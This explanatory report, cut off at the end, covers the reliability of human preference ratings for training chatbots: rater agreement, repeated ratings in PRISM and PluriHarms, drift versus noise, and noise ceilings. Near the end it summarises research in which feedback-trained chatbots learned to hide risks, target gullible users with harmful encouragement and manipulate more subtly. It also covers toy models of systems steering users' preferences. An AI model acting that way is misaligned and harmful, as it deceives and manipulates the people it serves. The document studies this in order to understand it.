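None of these ICCs can be used to estimate how reliably people rate chatbot answers. Raters read and compare two texts, which is a different skill from weighing a gamble. A reward model that pools many raters also has no parameter for one person's loss aversion or learning rate.

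Some lessons about method do apply. Developers can test whether raters understand the task by including pairs in which one answer is plainly worse, such as a copy of the other with a factual error added. If 10% of raters choose the worse answer, about 20% may be guessing, because guessers pick the better answer half the time. Developers can also give new raters a practice session and leave those ratings out of the training data.

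The stable group averages suggest that a pooled reward model could give similar scores from year to year even if its individual raters are inconsistent, as long as the developer keeps recruiting similar people. A system that adapts to one user can't average over many people, so it needs many more answers from that user, spread over several days.

A reliable parameter may also apply only to the kind of decision used to measure it. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports highly reliable and stable estimates of risk aversion and patience from choice tasks. The estimates correlated well with people's self-reported financial decisions but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas. An assistant that learned a user's attitude to risk from monetary gambles would therefore have little basis for applying it to, say, a choice between medical treatments.

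## How consistent people are when they rate chatbot answers

Developers who publish figures on the quality of their preference data usually report how often raters agree with each other. For InstructGPT, raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. That figure doesn't measure how often a rater would give the same answer if asked again.

Suppose that on every comparison, 84% of raters always prefer one answer and the other 16% always prefer the other. Two raters picked at random would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and each would agree with themselves 100% of the time. Now suppose instead that all the raters have the same weak preference, and each picks the more popular answer 84% of the time. Two raters would still agree 73% of the time, but a rater asked twice would also give the same answer only 73% of the time. In the first case, the developer has to decide whose preferences to follow,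 while in the second, collecting more ratings would reveal the preference they all share.

If each rating is an independent draw, people can't on average agree with each other more often than with themselves, so agreement between raters sets a lower limit on self-agreement. For InstructGPT's contractors, self-agreement was probably between 73% and 100%. Narrowing that range requires the same person to rate the same output twice, which Ghafouri and colleagues note is rare in the more widely used datasets.

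When people rate the same chatbot answers twice, they can agree with their own earlier ratings much more than they agree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were. Agreement between raters on overall similarity was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when raters saw some pairs again after a delay, with the answers in reverse order, their own ratings were highly stable. People may be less consistent when they judge which answer is better instead of how similar the answers are. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of answers, found that raters who disagreed with each other were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers, so some of the disagreement may come from raters who were unsure themselves.

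### Four kinds of answer

In their 2026 paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They divide ratings into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Main sign | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Large changes when the same item comes up again | Exclude it or give it less weight |
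| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot | Changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty task | Changes with the order of the options, or makes no sense given the content | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, possibly still forming | Stays the same across time and wording, and fits the rater's related views and behaviour | Train on it |

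Inconsistent answers can come from non-attitudes, weak preferences or constructed preferences, and it is hard to tell these apart from consistency alone. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that someone whose repeated two-option answers match only about half the time is probably producing non-attitudes. But as the kidney example showed, a person who chooses one option 60% of the time will match their own answer only 52% of the time. A constructed preference can also change between two identical questions if different considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes by looking at the content. They assume that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting, whereas a political question gives people something to weigh up.

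None of these checks can detect raters who interpret "helpful" differently from one another but each apply their own interpretation consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such differences by interviewing raters or by using differential item functioning, a statistical method that compares groups of raters who give similar scores overall to find items they rate differently. If two groups find a chatbot equally helpful on average, but one consistently gives lower ratings to its comforting replies, the groups may have different ideas of what "helpful" means. Clearer instructions could fix that, but they wouldn't remove a real difference in values.

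### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues tested these ideas on two existing datasets. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts where the same person had rated answers to both. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs.

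These figures are hard to interpret because the similarity requirement applied only to the prompts, not the answers. At the start of each PRISM conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt so that the participant could compare them. A participant who scores a good answer at 90 and a bad one at 40 is doing what the task asks. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers.

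The total of 683 is also puzzling, because in an appendix Ghafouri and colleagues list 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, and don't explain the difference. Most of these pairs are probably different answers to the same opening prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) counts 29,347 rated opening answers from 7,978 PRISM conversations, enough to form about 40,000 such pairs. The median rater's 56% is so close to the 55% in the appendix that it probably comes from the same data. If so, the 56% mostly shows that people like some answers more than others.

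In the larger pool, the share of inconsistent pairs stays between 54% and 55% as the prompt-similarity threshold rises from 0.60 to 1.00, and the appendix presents this as a robustness check. But a stricter threshold only makes the prompts more alike. Pairs with different answers remain in the pool, so the stable rate isn't evidence that raters contradict themselves.

The strongest evidence comes from 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that was still forming. In one non-attitude case, a person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral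 answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. The artifacts included an answer that only repeated the user's prompt, which one person scored at 47 and 1.

All 44 cases are in the sample because the scores differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical answers received similar scores, so we can't calculate how often people contradicted themselves. The 44 cases would be 10% of the identical repeats if PRISM contains 440 of them, and 73% if it contains 60. The 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent cases only, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings.

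The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues take the close link between content and category as a sign that their categories are meaningful, but they had used the content to assign the categories. A rater could have had a reason to score the same greeting differently, for instance if it came after a serious question or appeared beside a much better reply. The researchers matched the prompt, answer and model, but apparently not the rest of the conversation.

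Some of the repeats may come from the same occasion. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two answers from the same model. When the prompt was "Hello" or "Thank you", the two answers could easily have been identical. A person who gives different scores to identical answers shown side by side may be confused about the task, or may think the researchers want them to choose a winner. The difference in scores wouldn't show how stable their preferences are over time.

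The 15-point cut-off is another problem. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores, and they describe anything larger as more than ordinary noise. But if these differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, noise alone will push about a third of them past one standard deviation. Developers might do better with a threshold based on whether a change affects training, which Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest as an option. If an answer's score falls from 90 to 70 and the alternative stays at 40, the rater still prefers the same answer, but a fall from 55 to 45 could reverse the preference if the alternative is at 50.

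### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), English-speaking raters in the United States scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They did not rate chatbot answers. No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. They used seven pairs of prompts and 100 raters, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%).

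In four of the seven pairs, however, the prompts differed in ways that should affect the ratings. In one pair, the first prompt asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, and the second asked for more graphic abuse over several days. In their detailed analysis of these four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues counted a rater as consistent if they scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. About 106 comparisons met this standard, so the same researchers considered more than two fifths of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons correct. The main text defines "consistent" differently for these pairs, but only the appendix's definition fits the total of 240.

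The other three pairs are a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. The two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of the 281 comparisons, and by more than 30 in 17%. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

The two reactor prompts had average ratings of 80 and 65, so the wording seems to have shifted ratings in one direction. It's debatable whether raters were wrong to score them differently, because the prompt with the lower average asked how to maximise the reactor's power output, which may sound less malicious than asking how to increase its reactivity while ignoring alarms. Another pair asked how to look for security flaws in an app. The two versions had almost the same average, 48 and 49, yet 22% of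 raters changed their score by more than 30 points. The wording may have affected different people in opposite ways, or these people might have changed their scores even with identical wording. We can't distinguish these explanations without repeats of the same prompt.

### Removing the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters would change the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. That sounds like a large effect, but "inconsistent" means something different here. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme:

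inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme / expected variance for a random set of their scores

This ratio compares ratings of different prompts, which people may have good reasons to score differently. Suppose one person gives four prompts about self-harm 95, 95, 100 and 100, while another gives them 20, 45, 70 and 95. If their scores vary equally overall, the second person will have a higher ratio, even if each person would repeat their own scores next week.

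Raters in the more consistent half scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio (higher means less consistent) and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But strict raters may look consistent simply because someone who rates nearly everything on a dangerous theme as extremely harmful has little room to vary their scores within it.

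The paper doesn't explain how it gets 18.6% from the simulation in its appendix, which repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Verdicts changed on 17 prompts when raters were drawn only from the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The paper also doesn't report what happens if half the raters are removed at random. Small panels are unstable in any case. If 60% of raters consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict about 32% of the time.

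Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio from raters' age, education, politics and psychological traits, but these explained almost none of its variation. The ratio varied several times as much between themes as between people. A developer therefore couldn't use raters' backgrounds to screen out those with high ratios in advance, and might learn more by examining the themes on which most people's scores vary widely. Ghafouri and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether removing or downweighting raters improves the trained system.

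### Richer noise models

One reply is that developers already have the tools to deal with inconsistent ratings. They could extend the Bradley-Terry model to let the noise level vary by rater or by comparison. The model would then rely less on erratic raters and ambiguous questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but say the four categories are still useful. If someone has no preference, their answer contains no information about their values. If they constructed a preference from the wording, their answer contains some information, but only about the question as worded. A developer whose model treats both as noise can't know whether to discard the answer or rewrite the question. They also argue that standard noise models are badly suited to errors that tend to go in one direction, as they believe the errors in the harm ratings do.

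The second argument is weaker than the first. A model can include a parameter for each rater's strictness, which would absorb a steady lean towards permissiveness, and it could also include an effect of wording. But if each person rates each answer only once, in one wording, the model can't distinguish an unusual taste from a reaction to the wording or a random slip. The repeated and reworded questions that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would supply the data needed to separate them.

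### Choices repeated after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one of the few direct tests of whether people repeat their choices between chatbot answers. Participants supplied questions they had recently asked ChatGPT, along with personal details for a chatbot to remember. For each question, they compared an answer that used these memories with one that didn't. They could rate one answer as much better or slightly better, or both as about the same. The researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially.

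Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs of answers without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). When they had originally called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better".

Even the slight preferences probably repeated more often than they would by chance. People could also answer "about the same", which they did for about 18% of pairs in the main data. Someone who gave that answer 18% of the time and otherwise picked at random would repeat a preference only 41% of the time. Because people could answer "about the same", some of the preferences that didn't repeat had turned into ties instead of reversing.

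With only 75 choices, these percentages are very uncertain. Treating the choices as independent gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 77% for the overall figure, and the true uncertainty is greater because all the choices came from ten people. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. It fits the kidney studies, where people mostly changed their answers when the choice was close, but ten people are too few to establish how large the gap is for chatbot answers in general.

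The researchers nevertheless used it to decide which data to keep. They dropped the slight preferences, leaving 291 pairs for training and testing their reward model. This probably removed some noise, but the model's reported accuracy of 73% therefore applies only to cases where people felt strongly.

A larger test needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project would add $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, separated by 20 or more other items. That many repeats would be enough to estimate consistency across the whole project, but not to judge individual raters. If a rater matches their earlier answer on 15 of 20 repeats, their true consistency rate could plausibly be from 53% to 89%.

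In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them judge a new set of models in new conversations. Because the models and conversations had changed, this was not a test-retest study. A model adapted to each person's old ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's ratings together. We would expect this result if individual ratings were mostly noise, if people's tastes had changed in two years, or if most people like the same things in a chatbot.

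### Psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then separately scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

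Agreement was poor on all eight. The ICC for a single rater, here the share of variance in scores due to differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD.

The lowest ICC was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot conveyed its limitations. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2. In an interview afterwards, they explained that a high score required the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2, so averaging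 their scores gives a 3, which reflects neither standard.

Asking the stricter psychiatrist to rate the answers again wouldn't reveal this difference, since nearly all the answers could get a 2 both times. A developer would learn more from the interviews, and could then decide whether to require the chatbot to say that it is an AI.

Experts don't always disagree this much. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rated emotional support from chatbots on narrower questions. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80 on whether an answer soothed the user and 0.69 on whether it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view. Narrower questions may leave less room for interpretation, although the experts, answers and measures of agreement also differed between the two studies.

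Jafari and colleagues conclude that their psychiatrists disagreed on principle, not because of measurement error. The scores and interviews support this for boundaries, but the evidence is less clear for the other factors. Some psychiatrists gave higher scores than others overall, but the remaining disagreement could come from different views of particular answers or from random variation in each person's scores. Because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, the study can't measure how consistent any of them was, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. If the psychiatrists rated the suicide answers again a month later and gave the same scores, their disagreement would reflect lasting differences in judgment, but if they changed their own scores as often as they had disagreed with each other, most of it could be noise.

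## Telling a change of values from noise

Suppose someone answers the same questions in two sessions, and 80% of the answers match. This person might have fixed values and give their usual answer to each question 89% of the time. Or they might make no random errors but have permanently changed their mind about a fifth of the questions, which is called drift. Drift and noise need different remedies, because collecting more answers averages out noise, but drift makes the old answers out of date.

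### Why two sessions are not enough

Researchers can tell these two cases apart by adding a third session. If the mismatches are pure noise, the first and third sessions will also match 80% of the time, because random errors don't build up. If the person changes their mind about another random fifth of the questions before the third session, the match between the first and third falls to 68% (0.8² + 0.2², since some answers change back). If the person changed their mind only between the first two sessions, the third session will match the second completely and the first 80% of the time.

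With four weekly sessions, the made-up results might look like this:

| Matching answers | One week apart | Two weeks apart | Three weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Noise and drift | 85% | 80% | 72% |

The same reasoning works for fitted parameters. If a parameter moves by a random amount each week, then across many people

average squared difference = 2 × noise variance + weeks apart × weekly drift variance

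Two sessions are not enough to separate noise from drift. If the average squared difference between sessions one week apart is 0.10, it could be all noise, all drift or any mixture. If it is 0.14 between sessions two weeks apart, the extra week added 0.04, so the weekly drift variance is 0.04. The other 0.06 of the one-week difference is noise from two sessions, so the noise variance is 0.03 per session.

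A third session is still needed even when questions are repeated within a session. If a person's answers differ more between days than within a session, the cause could be a temporary mood, and only a later session can show whether the change lasted.

Drift is much easier to detect in a group than in one person. With 60 repeated questions, the standard error of one person's match rate is about five percentage points, as large as the drop from 85% to 80%. Averaging over 100 people reduces it to about half a point, but the average doesn't show which of them changed.

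### Practice, fatigue and simpler rules

Even when agreement falls over time, people's values may not have changed. In a study with regular sessions, a person's first and fourth sessions are further apart than their first and second, but the person has also had more practice by the fourth. Practice could therefore explain the weak decline in agreement in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. To separate time from practice, researchers can randomly assign some people to return after two days and others after two weeks, with no sessions in between. Both groups will have had the same practice, so lower agreement in the two-week group must come from something other than practice.

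People who grow careless contradict themselves more within a session, and their fitted weights all shrink in proportion, whereas a change of values should alter the ratios between the weights.

To check for fatigue, researchers can compare answers from the start and end of each session. If tiredness leads someone to look only at life years by question 50, they should consider other features again at the start of the next session. If they don't, short-term tiredness is probably not the cause, although they may be bored with the whole study.

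A shift to simpler rules is harder to interpret. Some participants in the kidney study relied more and more on their most important feature, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Mental fatigue might have led people to ignore the other features, in which case a developer should probably prefer the earlier answers, which took every feature into account. Or people might have worked out what mattered to them as they went along, in which case the later answers are better. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving some participants shorter sessions. If those participants simplify as much as the others, fatigue is a less likely cause.

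When people give ratings, their standards can also shift while their preferences stay the same. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which trains AI agents on scores that people give in real time, addresses this by comparing scores only within windows of ten, or about five seconds. It treats differences smaller than 5% of the scale as no preference. The method assumes that a rater's standard is roughly constant within each window. If it is, a rater who becomes stricter over an hour will have little effect on the comparisons.

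### Asking people why they changed

Two participants could both start giving less weight to dependents, one because they decided on reflection that patients without children deserve an equal chance, and the other because they stopped reading the line about them. Their choices and fitted weights could be identical. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices why individuals had changed, and conclude that researchers also need to collect participants' reasons.

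In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for chatbot answers. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations on topics such as homework, shopping and travel. When they later opened an email that seemed related to a conversation, the extension showed it to them again and asked whether they would now rate it differently. Over two weeks, they re-rated 71 conversations, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in eight.

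Random variation should produce about as many rises as falls, unless the first ratings were near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. Of the five reported ratings, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence given five tests. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but the p-value was 0.068, probably because the researchers ran the test on each participant's average and only a few participants changed their ratings.

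The interviews are more informative. One participant told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then lowered her rating after learning that the policy had been repealed. She presumably wanted accurate answers all along, so her beliefs had changed rather than her values. A developer should use the later rating here, because it shows more accurately how well the answer served her. Another participant said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, so measuring people's judgments can itself change them.

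Researchers can test the effect of new information by giving it to a random half of the participants between sessions. If only that half changes, and in the direction the information supports, the information is probably the reason. Researchers can also show participants two of their own conflicting answers, without saying which came first, and ask which one they stand by. Someone who has changed their mind should usually pick the later answer, while someone who is indifferent may say either is fine. People might feel pressure to choose one, so "either" should be an explicit option.

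People don't always report their reasons accurately. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers had 50 people compare AI-written responses. In 200 trials, they swapped the response a person had chosen for the one they had rejected. Some people accepted the swap and gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. Others didn't identify the swap, but their reasons still fitted their original choice. Some may have noticed and not said so.

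In the kidney study, people who completed all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them. The scores were furthest from the fitted weights among people with the most stable answers, although the difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people used few features but reported using more. They may instead have used the other features only to break ties, which a model fitted to their choices could easily miss.

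A stated reason is more credible if it predicts what the person does next. If someone says they now care more about waiting time, their answers to new questions in the next session should give it more weight.

### Which preference to train on

Even if researchers knew why someone's preferences had changed, the developer would still have to choose which ones to use. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by things like fatigue or lapses of attention.

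People sometimes want to bind their future selves, which is a reason to follow their first preference. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If this is a moment of weakness, the assistant should probably stick to her original instructions. But if her doctor has since told her that her diet is fine, sticking to them would be wrong.

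The latest preference usually reflects the most experience, and it belongs to the person who has to live with the result. It is unreliable when the person was tired in the last session or when someone has manipulated them.

Averaging a person's answers makes sense if the differences between them are noise, since the errors partly cancel out. It fails if the person has really changed their mind. If someone used to treat a dependent as worth ten life years and now says two, the average is six, which they may never have believed.

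The remaining candidate is the preference the person endorses after reflection. Reflection should filter out slips and moods, and people may have more reason to trust a system that follows their considered view. But someone has to decide how much reflection is enough, and whoever chooses the information and arguments people consider can steer the outcome. Some people will remain undecided even after reflecting. For people whose preferences are still forming, Keswani and colleagues suggest continuing to ask them questions and aligning the system with the preferences they settle on.

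### When the system can change the person

In the cases discussed so far, the person's preferences change independently of the system. Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when the system can change them. They extended the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes an action, moves to a new state with some probability and receives a reward. In their version, the person also has a "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change the person's cognitive state.

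The designer then has to decide whose evaluation counts at each step. Two of the options are

initial reward = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₀(step 2) + …

real-time reward = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

The first is the fixed target from the therapy chatbot example, and the second changes with the person.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and scores it at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further one at +100. Under real-time reward, the system gets more reward by converting Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead.

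Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences doesn't fully solve this. The system can't raise its score by changing the preferences used for scoring, but it can still do so by changing Bob. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the system's best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he loses interest. Retraining the system later may not help, because Bob would express the same preferences again.

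A system can even gain by moving someone away from the preferences it was trained on. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants more than anything to be a poet. A system scored by that ambition does best by encouraging him to become a poet and remain one. But living as a poet makes him hate it, so he ends up scoring each step at −10 while the system still earns a high reward by his original standard.

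Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either reward undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing. They also point out that the same model could describe good influence, with identical numbers, if we replaced the conspiracy theories with exercise that someone dislikes at first and later enjoys. The model therefore can't be used to determine which changes are legitimate.

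These are toy examples, chosen to show that each objective can fail. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, using KTO and feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the chatbot's later messages more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead.

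Of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, this one comes closest to changing the person, and they call its set-up unrealistic. In their other settings, the chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. When only 2% of users in therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users while behaving well with the rest. However, the researchers had written hints of gullibility into those users' background information, and these hints may be easier to detect than the signs real people give. Further safety training and filtering out bad conversations only partly worked, and in some cases led to subtler manipulation.

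A developer can't avoid the problem by ignoring feedback once the system is in use. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a user's preferences can switch without warning, a system that never uses feedback on its actions will make mistakes in proportion to how long it runs. A system that corrects itself after the first mistake following each switch makes only about as many mistakes as there are switches. But the proof assumes that the feedback reliably shows what the user wants. With noisy feedback, a system that updated after every complaint would often react to random errors.

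### Giving recent answers more weight

One way to follow gradual changes is to give newer answers more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO to do this. Their method multiplies the training penalty for each comparison by

weight = γ^(age of the comparison)

where γ is between 0 and 1, and the newest comparisons have an age of zero. With γ at 0.95, a comparison counts for about half as much once it is 13 or 14 time steps old. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

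Son and colleagues divide the resulting error into learning error, which comes from having too little data, and tracking error, which comes from using out-of-date data. Lowering γ reduces tracking error but increases learning error.

Suppose a participant in a kidney study treats a dependent as worth five life years in three sessions and ten in the next two. A plain average of the five sessions gives seven. If each session counts for half as much as the one after it, the average is 8.9, which is much closer to the participant's current value of ten.

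If the participant's values never changed and the sessions differ only because of noise, five sessions with those weights reduce noise only as much as 2.8 equally weighted ones. With 60 questions per session, the participant answers 300 questions, but the estimate is only as precise as an equally weighted one based on about 170. Its standard error is a third larger than it would be if all five sessions had equal weight.

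The weighting therefore helps only when the change is large enough compared with the noise. For the shift from five life years to ten, it reduces the average squared error unless the standard error of a single session's estimate exceeds about seven life years. For a shift from five to six, it would increase that error if the standard error exceeded about 1.4 life years.

Son and colleagues tested large changes that they had created themselves. In one experiment, the training labels shifted gradually from American survey opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The recency-weighted model predicted the new preferences more than 60% of the time, against around 55% for ordinary DPO. In another, the labels switched from one reward model's preferences to another's partway through the data. When most of the preferences changed and the switch came late, the recency-weighted model was ahead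 by up to 20 percentage points.

Son and colleagues also report that their method matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, and conclude that it does no harm even if the drift is too small to matter. But the labels in that test came from a reward model, so they didn't vary with mood or attention as a person's answers do. With γ at 0.95 over 100 time steps, the weighting reduces 10,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 3,900. That may be enough when the labels are consistent, but a developer with a few hundred noisy answers from one user needs to keep a larger share of the data.

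Choosing γ is also harder outside a simulation. Son and colleagues set γ from a known limit on how much preferences can drift in their theoretical guarantee, and from the date of the change in one experiment. A developer would first have to estimate the drift by asking the same people the same questions in at least three sessions.

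## Testing whether the model predicts later choices

Once researchers know how steady someone's answers are, they can test whether the fitted model predicts choices the person hasn't made yet. Developers depend on these predictions because a trained system will mostly face questions that nobody asked during elicitation.

Almost any model fits the answers that produced it, so a fair test needs answers that the model has never seen. Researchers can get them in four ways, listed here from easiest to hardest:

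| Test | What researchers do | What a pass justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | Fit the model to most of a person's answers and predict the rest | Filling in similar questions that the person skipped that day |
| Later session | Fit the model to one session and predict answers in another | Relying on the model for about as long as the gap between sessions |
| Different task | Predict answers in another format or on another topic | Treating the parameters as a description of the person, beyond one kind of question |
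| Real decisions | Predict choices that have consequences | Letting a system act for the person in decisions of that kind |

Cousins and colleagues' models predicted about 90% of held-out choices between kidney patients. That is good evidence that the models would predict choices between other pairs of kidney patients, but it doesn't show whether the same weights would predict how participants would allocate ventilators.

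Each test also needs a simple baseline to compare the model against. If 80% of people choose patient A in some pair, a model that predicts A for everyone will be right 80% of the time without using any information about individuals.

Comparing a model's accuracy within the same session and in a later session helps to detect change in how a person answers. If the model predicts 85% of held-out answers from the same day but only 78% two weeks later, on equally hard questions, the way the person answers has probably changed. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, accuracy fell by only a few percentage points, even for the least stable participants.

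### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model can't predict every choice if people contradict themselves. Researchers can estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, by asking the same people the same questions again.

Suppose a person picks their usual option on a two-option question with probability p. Their answers on two occasions match if they pick the usual option both times or the other option both times, so

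repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The best possible model always predicts the usual option and is right with probability p. Writing a for repeat agreement and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With 80% repeat agreement, the best model would therefore be right 89% of the time.

This assumes that p is the same for every question. Suppose instead that the person is certain about 60% of the questions and flips a coin on the other 40%. Repeat agreement is still 80% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but the best model is now right only 80% of the time, because it gets half the coin flips wrong. All other mixes of questions fall between these two cases:

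a ≤ noise ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

So with 80% agreement, the maximum accuracy is between 80% and 89%. Researchers can narrow this range by asking each question many times and estimating p separately for each.

The calculation also assumes that the two answers are independent draws with the same p, that the repeated questions are about as hard as the test questions, and that the model can't predict momentary slips. The estimated ceiling will be too high if people remember their first answers, and too low for a same-session test if their values change between sessions. Agreement on the six repeated kidney pairs doesn't give the ceiling for randomly generated pairs, which may be easier or harder.

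Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by repeat agreement to show how close the model comes to human consistency. This ratio can exceed 1 because repeat agreement compares two noisy answers, while accuracy compares one noisy answer with a noiseless prediction. The kidney participant who picks patient A 60% of the time gives the same answer twice only 52% of the time, but a model that always predicts A is right 60% of the time, so the ratio is 1.15. For two-option questions, the ratio can be as high as 1.21, so a model with a ratio of 1 may still have room to improve.

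The same formula gives the maximum accuracy of a reward model that pools many raters, if we replace repeat agreement with agreement between raters. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the best possible pooled model would correctly predict between 73% and 84% of a randomly chosen contractor's choices. To do better, a developer would need a model that gives different scores for different raters.

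### How noise weakens correlations

Noise also makes correlations look weaker than they are, which statisticians call attenuation. If the errors in two measurements are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose people's true concern for fairness correlates at 0.5 with how much they tend to give away in a game with real money. If the fitted weight on fairness has a reliability of 0.5 and the game has a reliability of 0.8, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.32. Even a true correlation of 1 would appear as 0.63.

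Researchers can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root. The corrected figure estimates how closely the underlying traits are related, but it doesn't improve the predictions. A developer who uses the fitted fairness weight still gets predictions with a correlation of 0.32, and can only approach 0.5 by measuring people more accurately.

Mistakes about reliability also distort the correction. If researchers thought the fairness weight had a reliability of 0.3 when it was actually 0.5, they would report a corrected correlation of about 0.65. If the same bad mood affected both measurements, their errors would not be independent, and the corrected figure could be too high.

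### Digital twins

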